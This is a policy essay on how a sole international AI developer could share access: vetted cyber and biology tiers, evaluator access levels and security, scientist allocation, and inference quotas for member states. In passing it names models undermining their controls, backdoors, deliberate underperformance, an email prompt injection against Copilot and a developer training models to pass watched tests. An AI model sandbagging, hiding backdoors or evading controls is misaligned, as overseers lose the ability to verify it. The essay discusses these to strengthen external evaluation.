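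OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September. OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and two in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* reports more than 70,000 findings that people had marked as fixed, but those came from the company's scanning product, Codex Security, and don't measure what vetted access added.

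In the life sciences, OpenAI offers a family of specialised models called GPT-Rosalind. It opened the programme to American companies in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants need legitimate research with a clear public benefit, rules to prevent misuse, and a secure system that only approved staff can enter.

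Rosalind also has two levels, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as planning experiments, and Research is for frontier biology. Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring, even though their work is less sensitive. This makes sense if OpenAI knows less about them. A developer can check people thoroughly before they start or monitor them closely afterwards, and a small laboratory without a compliance department may much prefer close monitoring.

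A separate programme relaxes the biology safeguards on OpenAI's ordinary models. Its terms, in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, require the organisation to have a named person who watches for misuse by its own staff, a danger that the identity checks miss. The organisation must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

OpenAI's published results for Rosalind measure its ability. In one test, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences, and the model predicted their function. The best of its ten attempts beat more than 95% of past scores by human experts. Counting only the best attempt overstates the model's typical performance, though a laboratory could also try ten designs and keep one.

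None of this shows whether the vetting works. In their announcements, both companies say how many flaws were found and how many customers were approved, but not how many applicants they rejected or how many approved users they caught misusing a model. A sole developer should publish the two missing figures, because otherwise its member states would have to trust that its checks are good.

### How vetted access can fail

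| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of a vetted firm misuses access | Requests about systems that the firm has no permission to test | Limits on the number of users, a written authorisation for each test, and a colleague who reviews the records |
| Someone steals credentials | Logins from new devices, or a sudden jump in use | Physical security keys, API keys that expire within hours, and spending limits |
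| Large firms gain a lead over small ones | Customers leave excluded firms for admitted ones and give access as the reason | Admission of competitors at the same time, and finished results for those still waiting |
| The programme misses defenders in poorer countries | Few members there, and slower repair of flaws that members elsewhere have already fixed | Free access and training, with national or regional teams that apply for many small organisations |

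Employees are probably a bigger danger than malicious applicants. In the example above, the developer admitted 4,741 organisations, one of them malicious. If each had 20 approved users, about 95,000 people would have access, and if one in 10,000 abused it, there would be nine or ten abusers. Background checks would help only against those with a record. Requiring written authorisation is more useful, because software can check whether the system under attack is the one the owner agreed to have tested.

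OpenAI holds customers responsible for everything done through their approved credentials and removes the usual limits on their liability. This gives firms a strong reason to watch their staff, but also a reason not to report problems they discover, particularly if they are small firms that the bill could ruin. A sole developer could encourage firms to report incidents by reducing the penalty for those that do so within a day.

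Unauthorised access has already happened. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. Because the weak point was a supplier, the developer needs to vet its contractors at least as thoroughly as its customers.

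David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the admitted companies probably had access. The later limit of 25 users for Specialized Access therefore seems sensible, though a large bank may find it too small.

A thief who uses the model heavily should be easier to spot. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Mythos moment?* that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview. A small water company would notice an unexpected bill of that size, but a software company that scans millions of lines of code every night might not, so the alarm should depend on each customer's normal use. Replacing API keys weekly is also too slow, because a stolen key could work for days. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access on 15 December.

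The unfairness between firms is harder to detect. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and suggests watching whether members start building products that nobody else can match. Share prices are a poor early sign. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the shares of several cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the Mythos announcement, which many people attributed to fear that AI would make existing security products obsolete.

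A sole developer could avoid most of the lobbying by admitting whole classes of organisation under published criteria, such as every payment system above a certain size. The criteria can still favour big firms. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for evidence such as a recognised security certificate or a programme that has paid people to report bugs for at least a year, and a small manufacturer may have neither. Anthropic offers small testing firms an easier route, which requires two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a recent piece of work, among other things.

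Many excluded firms don't need access to the model if they can get its output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs without prompting it themselves. Security companies can build it into their products on similar terms. This is much safer than direct access and could reach far more people, but it won't remove the competitive advantage entirely, because the security company building the product still has access to the model that its customers lack.

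Poorer countries may need help most. The International Monetary Fund warns in *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) that attackers may target regions with weaker defences, leaving emerging and developing economies disproportionately exposed. But most of the subsidies so far have started in the United States. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations with few resources, such as water utilities and small banks, beginning with American ones and later extending to partner countries. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a smaller Anthropic scheme that gives American state and local governments credits for publicly available models, but not for Mythos.

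A company can reasonably give access first to organizations in its own country, but an international developer would have promised its benefits to all its members. It could reserve some free access and training for each member. A water utility in Malawi with one computer technician might not have time to apply, and would still struggle to use a model that writes cyberattacks. It would gain more if a regional security team had the access, scanned the software that many such utilities share, and sent someone to install the fixes.

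## Giving researchers and evaluators deeper access

A vetted firm may get a model with fewer safeguards, but it still sees only the model's outputs. Evaluators and scientists sometimes need to look inside the model. Evaluators check whether the developer's models are safe, and their findings help decide which tier a capability belongs in. To do this, they have to see things the developer would rather keep private. Scientists use the models in their research or study how they work. They want a share of a scarce resource, so it may be reasonable to make them wait.

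### Why a monopoly needs evaluators more

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, in what OpenAI (2025) described as the first exercise of its kind. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which summarises Anthropic's results, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with harmful requests more readily than comparable Claude models. Each company had good reason to look hard for the other's mistakes and had the staff and tests to find them.

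A sole developer would have no rivals, so few people outside it would have trained a comparable model, and customers couldn't notice a flaw by comparing two products. A mistake that the developer's own staff missed would probably last until an outside evaluator found it or somebody got hurt.

Evaluators also need early access. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking the final version just before release misses too much. By then, the developer's staff may have used a dangerous model internally for months, and many risks depend on the developer's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model. Apollo therefore wants *embedded* evaluators, who work inside the developer with the same access as an employee.

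### What each level of access reveals

Jacob Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into the model itself, information about it, and time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they combine these into three levels:

| | Level 1 (black-box) | Level 2 (grey-box) | Level 3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Also fine-tuning, and the probability of each word | Also activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal |
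| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how the safeguards work | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Also the contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter settings |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| What an evaluator can find | Obvious weaknesses, and a rough upper limit on dangerous abilities | Some hidden abilities that questions miss, and more exact estimates | Hidden abilities and behaviour that the other levels may miss, including deliberate underperformance |
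| Security cost | Low, though a dishonest evaluator could use an unrestricted version to plan an attack | Clues to the model's size and design, and ways round the safeguards if notes leak | Enough detail to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even the weights |

A simple calculation shows why Level 1 can miss a rare danger. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it:

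1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Once the model has millions of users, some of them will see it every day. At Level 2 the evaluator can work out the risk without waiting for the answer to appear. If the answer is three words long, and the model gives those words probabilities of 5%, 4% and 5%, the chance of the whole answer is

0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0001

This works best for short answers, because there are too many ways of wording a long one to check them all.

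One kind of access can't fully replace another. Some models have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can only query the model may never find the trigger, even with all the documents about the model. Full access is also of little use without enough time to use it. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A sole developer could give them months, because it would have no rival to hurry it.

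Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms, but says it may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to Levels 1, 2 and 3, and read the Code as making Level 1 the minimum, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible. The Code is more specific about time, suggesting that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

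A treaty for a sole developer should name the kinds of access rather than borrow the Code's wording. The Code defines best practice as what model providers generally accept, so if there were only one provider at the frontier, whatever it did would be best practice.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 today without much security risk. They suggest Level 3 for large jumps in capability, when the decision to release depends on the results. Most new models from a sole developer would fit that description, so Level 3 should be its default, with Level 1 for minor updates. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried Level 3 on a closed model.

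### The security risks of letting evaluators in

The most detailed account of what could go wrong comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draw on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and governments. Google supported the project. They identify seven risks, and illustrate them with cases that mostly didn't involve evaluators:

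| Risk | Case | Some of the proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, may have copied its models by querying them in bulk | A test environment that data can't leave, with recorded sessions |
| Reconstruction of its methods | US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing details of its AI computing systems | Access only to what the evaluation needs |
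| Tampering | The maker of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot, built it by retraining an open model | None listed separately |
| Getting past safeguards | Hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data | Fine-tuning in a sealed environment, agreed rules on disclosure |
| Accidental exposure | Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a file-sharing network | Secure handling, staff training, a duty to report incidents |
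| Stolen credentials | Attackers used a chatbot's stolen login tokens to take data from Salesforce customers | Physical security keys, alerts for unusual activity |
| Access that outlasts the review | A contractor of Anthropic's left a folder open to anyone | Credentials that expire automatically |

The LLaMA case is the closest to the problem a sole developer would face, since Meta had chosen the recipients.

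Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access adds to each risk. The most dangerous is the ability to change a model's internals, which they rate high for tampering, bypassing safeguards and lasting unauthorised access. It is odd, then, that their list of controls has no separate entry for tampering. A sensible control would be to let evaluators alter only a copy of the model, which the developer never puts into service and deletes afterwards. Access limited to asking questions is among the safest kinds overall, but they still rate it high for bypassing safeguards.

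They recommend agreeing on common terms (they suggest Charnock's three levels), setting shared standards for granting and ending access, and collecting incident reports so that the ratings improve. A sole developer could do the first two fairly easily, because it would need to agree with its evaluators but not with a dozen other companies. Learning from incidents would be harder with only one developer to learn from, so the developer should report near misses as well.

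The ratings are explicitly provisional. More importantly, they cover only the danger of giving an evaluator access. Hurel and colleagues accept that restricting access makes evaluators less likely to find problems, but no rating reflects this danger. A security officer who used the ratings alone would nearly always have a reason to refuse. Anyone using them to decide on a request should write down next to each risk what problems the access might reveal.

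### Remote sessions, secure rooms and indirect questions

In a *monitored remote session*, the evaluator logs in from elsewhere to a test environment on the developer's computers. The evaluator can run experiments but can't download the model, the developer records the session, and the login expires on an agreed date. This is cheap and lets people take part from any country. It suits Levels 1 and 2, but the developer can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

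A developer that can watch recordings of every test could train its next model to pass those tests without making it any safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the need to protect both the developer's designs and the evaluator's results "mutual privacy", and notes that researchers have barely explored it. An independent body could keep the recordings and open them only if it suspected a leak.

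A *secure room* on the developer's premises offers more protection. Charnock and colleagues mention measures used in other industries, such as rooms for reading documents, escorts, background checks and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. Evaluators in the building can also talk to the engineers, who may know about problems nobody has written down. But the travel shuts out some experts from distant or poor countries, and evaluators may become friendly with the people they are checking.

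The third option is a *query system*, like Shevlane's arrangement in which the developer runs a researcher's program and returns only the findings. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) describes a version in which the evaluator first tries the program on a mock model with mock data. Query systems work well for planned experiments but poorly for exploratory work, because each new idea requires another submission.

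With a remote session or a query system, the evaluator also has to trust that the developer is running the right model. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might offer researchers a slightly different model from the one it sells. One solution is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model in service. More advanced techniques can prove that a calculation used a particular model without revealing the model, but Charnock and colleagues say they still need to become more efficient for very large computations.

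A sole developer will probably need all three: the secure room for Level 3, remote sessions for routine evaluation and the query system for outside scientists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports broad academic agreement that secure facilities allow deeper scrutiny. It also reports that developers have put less in place than is possible.

### Sharing capacity among scientists

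A chemist who uses a model to plan experiments can usually apply for vetted access like anyone else, but scientists who study the models themselves need more unusual kinds of access. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists types of access, and much of the later work relies on this list. Besides sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying, it includes *meta* access, which covers background material such as the training data, snapshots from different stages of training, and families of related models.

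Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers to find out what kinds of access different researchers needed. Sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, but people trying to explain how a model works often needed to inspect and modify it. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would, among other things, keep old versions available. Replacing a model partway through an experiment can ruin months of a scientist's work, even if the new model is better for ordinary customers.

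There won't be enough computing capacity for everyone. Observatories and supercomputer centres have the same problem, and many ask scientists to submit proposals, which a panel of other scientists ranks. The US National Science Foundation already allocates computing by application through its National AI Research Resource pilot. For access to models, Harrington and Vermeulen describe a proposal by Percy Liang and colleagues for a review board. Applicants would submit their goals, the access they need and an ethics statement, and the board would advise the developer on which applications to accept.

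A telescope is only a partial model for this, because an observatory has no stake in what an astronomer discovers about a galaxy, while a developer may be badly embarrassed by what a scientist discovers about its model. A board that can only advise is therefore too weak, since the developer could reject exactly the projects that worried it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a large online platform may refuse a researcher's request for data only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously damage security or confidentiality. A sole developer should have similarly narrow grounds for refusal.

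Some research on models can also be harmful, unlike looking at a galaxy. The panel should judge scientific merit separately from the security check, so that nobody can reject an awkward proposal by calling it dangerous without explaining the danger.

Peer review takes a lot of work. Suppose that 1,000 teams apply, each spends two weeks on its proposal, and 200 succeed. The applications alone would use up

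1,000 × 2 weeks = 2,000 weeks

or about 40 years of a scientist's working time, four-fifths of it on proposals that fail. This may be worthwhile for large projects or those that need white-box access. For small ones, the developer could give any identified researcher a modest amount of free use without a review. It could also choose by lottery among proposals of similar quality, which would save the panel from arguing over tiny differences.

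Panels tend to favour established applicants, as do the legitimacy checks for biological tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites evidence that researchers from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society. It would help to reserve part of the capacity for first-time applicants and to hide applicants' names when the panel judges scientific merit.

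The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that a developer's employees may have much better models than outside safety researchers do, and argues for closing the gap so that outsiders can put far more AI labour into useful work. Under a sole developer, outsiders could end up using last year's model to help check this year's. But an unreleased model may have undiscovered dangers. The developer could let a few vetted safety researchers use it in the secure room, and give everyone else the newest model that has passed its tests.

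### Who chooses the evaluators

At present, AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators. Harrington and Vermeulen found that this lets companies favour research that matches their priorities or threatens their business less. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds that people who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats. A researcher banned by one company can still study another's models, but a ban by a sole developer would cut them off from every frontier model. Researchers might therefore be less critical of the developer, even if no one threatened them.

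Government evaluators can also be denied access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026, under public and political pressure, to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce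 and Goodfire.

The pilot allows serious work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of groups but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

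Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, show how much the details of an access agreement matter. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo may tell readers about these limits and how they affect its conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know when something important is missing. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions.

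*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling the terms of access, security, independence and legal protection before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict the evaluators once they find something worrying. The treaty governing a sole developer could set these terms permanently and have an independent panel choose and pay the evaluators. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists other proposals, including pooled funding, public declarations of conflicts of interest and an official list of auditors who take turns.

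**An independent panel.** Member states could use the panel to place spies inside the developer. The developer should therefore be able to reject a named person on security grounds, but it should have to give the panel its reasons and should have no say in the replacement. Rotation is also a security risk, because everyone who leaves takes secrets with them. If the panel replaced a team of six every four months, 90 newcomers would learn the developer's secrets in five years. Replacing only two members every four months would cut that to 30 and keep experienced people on the team.

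The panel's choices would be controversial however it made them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. Excluding these people would be a mistake, because they include many of the most experienced evaluators, but a panel that chose nobody else would struggle to persuade sceptical governments.

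**Protected research.** A *safe harbour* is a promise not to ban or sue people who look for flaws in good faith. One objection is that any attacker who gets caught will claim to be a researcher. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a remedy from Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in which researchers register their plans in advance and the developer checks flagged accounts against them. This would warn the developer about the test, so it would be better to register the plans with the panel, which could confirm that the work was genuine if an account was flagged.

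**A right to publish.** A report that explains how to get past a safeguard also helps criminals do it. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable as long as that time is limited. Otherwise, the developer could keep a finding secret for years by leaving the repair unfinished.

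Evaluators could publish their conclusions immediately and their methods after a fixed period, perhaps the 90 days that are standard for software flaws. Some methods, such as a way to get a model to give instructions for making a pathogen, should stay secret for as long as they work. In those cases the panel, not the developer, should decide what to leave out, and a few cleared experts from different countries should read the full report.

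## Setting inference quotas for member states

Scientists would compete for the developer's computers with a much larger group of users: the governments of its member states, and the hospitals, schools and firms that those governments supply. There probably wouldn't be enough capacity for all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size is growing about 3.4 times a year, while demand seems to be growing about ten times. If the two started level, after two years supply would cover only

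3.4² / 10² ≈ 12%

of demand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls its demand figures highly uncertain, and expects smaller and cheaper models to take over much everyday work.

Price currently determines who gets scarce inference capacity. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's engineers may use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which is more than many countries spend on health care per person in a year. A sole developer that sold all its capacity to the highest bidders would mostly serve people at rich companies like Apple.

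An inference quota for each state prevents this and gives its government something definite in return for the models it has promised not to build. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most nations will refuse binding rules on extreme AI risks without access that is "real, funded, and early". He compares the bargain to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promised to share peaceful technology with countries that gave up the bomb. Many poorer countries think they never got what the treaty promised them.

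### Tokens, chip-hours or a percentage

Tokens are the obvious unit, since companies already charge by them. The trouble is that they vary enormously in cost. A model has to read the whole of a request before it answers, and then keep its notes on that request in memory while it writes. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model:

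| Length of each request | Tokens of output per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

A million tokens of output could cost the developer forty times as much for a court that submits entire case files as for a tourist board that answers short questions. A quota on output tokens would therefore give the court a large hidden subsidy.

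A *chip-hour*, the use of one chip for one hour, measures the real cost more closely. But chips improve, so a state with old chips would get less from each hour than a state with new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of its TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was more powerful. The developer can fix this by defining a standard chip and converting hours on other chips into hours on that one.

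Even standard chip-hours become misleading if the amount is fixed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. Suppose a treaty promises a state enough capacity for a certain amount of agent work, equal to 1% of the total on the day of signing. If growth continued at that rate, and the developer's own capacity kept pace with the world's, the state's share would be

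1% / 4.6 ≈ 0.22% after one year

1% / 4.6² ≈ 0.05% after two

The state would still have everything it was promised, but countries that negotiated later would be far ahead of it. Fixing the quota in chip-hours would slow its relative decline without stopping it.

A percentage of capacity avoids this, but is hard to plan with. A hospital manager needs to know how many scans the model can read next month, and can't work that out from 0.4% of an unknown total. The treaty should therefore set each state's share as a percentage, and the developer should convert it every quarter into a published number of standard chip-hours. Ministries could still set their departments' budgets in tokens, provided they allowed for the length of the documents.

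### A worked allocation

The following figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for real ones. The developer has 100 member states with a combined population of 6 billion. It can supply 10 million chip-hours a day, or about 417,000 standard chips running continuously. A standard chip is one of the Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

The developer keeps 3 million chip-hours for personal allotments, outside researchers, its own safety tests and a reserve. The other 7 million go to states: 40% in equal parts, 40% by population and 20% by contribution to the developer's costs. A state with population p that pays a fraction c of all contributions gets

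7,000,000 × (0.4/100 + 0.4 × p/6,000,000,000 + 0.2 × c)

chip-hours a day. Before the contribution part, a state of 400,000 people gets 28,000 from the equal part and only 187 for its population, or about 28,200. A state of 1.45 billion gets the same 28,000 and another 677,000 for its population, or about 705,000.

The large state gets 25 times as much chip time in total, but the small one gets about 145 times as much per person. That is about four minutes a day for each person in the small state and less than two seconds in the large one.

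Some advantage for small states is reasonable. A country of 400,000 still needs a tax system, a weather service and defences against hackers, and these don't cost thousands of times less to run than in a giant country. But it doesn't need 145 times as much inference per head. If 5% were divided equally among states and 75% by population, the small state would get 3,850 chip-hours, and its advantage per head would fall to about 11 times.

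The choice of weights matters more to some states than to others. This table includes the contribution part:

| Equal / population / contribution | 400,000 people, pays 0.02% | 100 million people, pays 0.1% | 80 million people, pays 20% | 1.45 billion people, pays 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 28,500 | 76,100 | 345,000 | 845,000 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 42,400 | 66,700 | 341,000 | 520,000 |
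| 20 / 60 / 20 | 14,600 | 85,400 | 350,000 | 1,169,000 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 8,000 | 46,200 | 875,000 | 935,000 |

Moving weight from the equal part to the population part raises the share of every state with more than the average population, here 60 million, and lowers the share of the rest. The share of the rich state of 80 million changes little, because its population is close to the average. The contribution part affects it much more. Raising that part's weight to 60% more than doubles the rich state's share, but cuts the share of the poor state of 100 million by about 40% and that of the smallest state by over 70%.

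This makes states' votes fairly predictable. Most members would have below-average populations, because a few very populous states raise the average, so giving each state one vote would tend to enlarge the equal part. Votes in proportion to money would enlarge the contribution part. The treaty should therefore fix the weights and allow changes only if the members in favor are a majority and represent most of the population.

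The equal part of the quota also gives states a reason to split into several members. A state with several self-governing islands could ask for separate membership for each one and receive another 28,000 chip-hours for each additional member, so the treaty would need a strict definition of a member. The closest published formula, in which Forethought divides some of its project's equity half equally and half by population, would have the same weakness.

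### Two precedents

The original Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, based members' shares on use, starting with a forecast of international telephone traffic. Comsat, the American member, got 61%, Western Europe 30.5%, and Australia, Canada and Japan the remaining 8.5%. New members reduced everyone's share, but Comsat's could not fall below 50.6%.

A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. Intelsat then set each member's investment according to its recent share of satellite use, with a minimum of 0.05%, and adjusted it regularly. A country that accounted for 3% of use owned about 3% of the system and paid about 3% of its capital costs. Votes on the board were also based on investment, though no member could cast more than 40%. All users paid the same rate for the same kind of service. By the 1980s other countries were using the satellites much more, and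 the American share had fallen to roughly a quarter.

The Intelsat rule is a good way to share costs, and a sole developer could copy it by billing states for what they use, but it would be a poor way to share scarce capacity. Intelsat could launch another satellite when traffic grew, so one country's calls seldom blocked another's. If AI capacity is short, under the Intelsat rule the states that can afford the most use would also gain the most votes, and could then vote to keep their lead. Quotas therefore have to be set first, and the Intelsat rule used only to divide the costs.

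The US AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, tried something closer to rationing. It covered exports of advanced chips and sorted the world into three groups:

| Group | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Almost no limits |
| Most other countries | A cap on each country equal to about 50,000 leading chips in total from 2025 to 2027, or double that with a special agreement with the US government |
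| China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost no exports |

Small orders didn't count towards the framework's cap, and approved companies had separate allowances that rose over time. The framework measured the cap in processing power rather than number of chips, which is worth copying because a more powerful chip then uses up more of the cap.

The basic country cap ignored population. India and Malta had the same cap, so Malta's was more than 2,000 times as high per person. The groups also divided close partners, with ten members of the European Union in the top group and the other 17, including Poland, in the middle one.

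The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It complained that the rules would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Nobody found out whether the caps would have worked, but the complaint about second-class treatment is a reason not to name a top group of states. A population-based formula that gives Poland less than Germany is much easier for a Polish government to defend than a list that includes Germany but not Poland. Members would also want the formula in a treaty that no single government can cancel, since one government reversed the framework so quickly.

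### Unused shares, resale and busy hours

Many poor countries would not use all of their quota at first. Stauffacher points out that about a third of humanity is still offline. A rule that permanently cut the quota of any state that didn't use all of it would penalize these countries. It would also encourage governments to run pointless jobs at the end of each year to protect the next year's share.

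Letting states save unused quota without limit would cause a different problem, because an idle chip-hour can't be used later. If states left 20% of their capacity unused and could claim it later, after a year the developer would owe them 73 days of the total capacity it supplies to states. It would be simpler to release unused hours to other users each day, credit the state with most of the price, and leave its quota for the next year unchanged. Small states could also pool their quotas. Ten island countries might together run a good translation service that none of them could staff alone.

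Resale between states is more controversial. If a chip-hour sold for $2, the state of 400,000 people could lease out half of its 28,200 daily chip-hours for about $10 million a year, or $26 per inhabitant. It might reasonably prefer to spend that money on a new clinic than to keep the chip-hours. But a corrupt minister could sell the country's access cheaply to a friend abroad, and rich states could buy most of what the formula had given to poor ones.

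The developer could let states resell access on a public exchange that it runs, with leases of at most a year and covering at most half of a state's quota. Without the one-year limit, a government in debt might sell twenty years of access to get through a short crisis. The buyer's safety limits should apply to any access it buys, so that states can't use resale to get around them.

Daily totals also don't show peak demand. A state that uses its whole daily quota in eight office hours needs three times as many chips during those hours as it would if it spread the work evenly over the day. Peaks in different time zones would offset each other to some extent. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has dealt with peaks by cutting its customers' quotas at busy times and encouraging use at others. A state's quota could similarly combine a guaranteed number of chips at all times, for hospitals and other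 services that can't wait, with a daily total that counts night-time use at a lower rate. Less urgent work, such as digitising a land registry's old deeds, could then run at night.

The developer should keep some capacity in reserve for emergencies. If it set aside 5% of its total, it would have 500,000 chip-hours a day, almost 18 times the small state's quota, to lend after an earthquake or during an epidemic. Loans should expire after a couple of weeks unless someone renews them, and a war shouldn't qualify, because the developer would be supplying one side.

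War could also reduce the total supply of inference. Stauffacher describes how attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. If the developer lost a site, cutting every state's quota by the same percentage would affect hospitals as much as tourist boards. Each state should name its essential services in advance, up to a fixed fraction of its quota, and the developer should cut their access last.

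### Dividing a quota at home

A government that controls the whole national quota could give most of it to its security service and very little to a university that criticises it. The treaty can't settle every country's budget, but it could require each government to publish how it divides its share, at least in broad categories. It could also reserve part of each share, perhaps a third, for health, education and research, and have a body outside the ministries distribute it. Some countries already have programmes that could do this, such as the IndiaAI Mission, which provides public access to computing. The personal allotments should stay outside the quota so that no government can reduce them.

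### A quota is also a number of agents

The same chip-hours that read X-rays can run AI agents, and the number is larger than it sounds. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing its estimates of total output by 35 and by the 3.4 million chips gives about 4 agents per chip when each works with very long records, and about 50 when each works with the 25,000 tokens typical of coding tasks. The two states in the example could then run this many agents all day, before the contribution part:

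| State | Chips | Agents with very long records | Agents on typical coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 people | 1,175 | 4,900 | 59,000 |
| 1.45 billion people | 29,400 | 123,000 | 1.5 million |

These figures are rough. The developer's best model would probably be larger than Kimi K2.6, so each chip would support fewer agents, but it could support more if agents spent part of their time waiting for other software. Even so, a very small country might have one agent that can program without rest for every seven inhabitants. Most of the work would be harmless or useful, but 59,000 agents could also look for weaknesses in every bank in a neighbouring country on the same afternoon.

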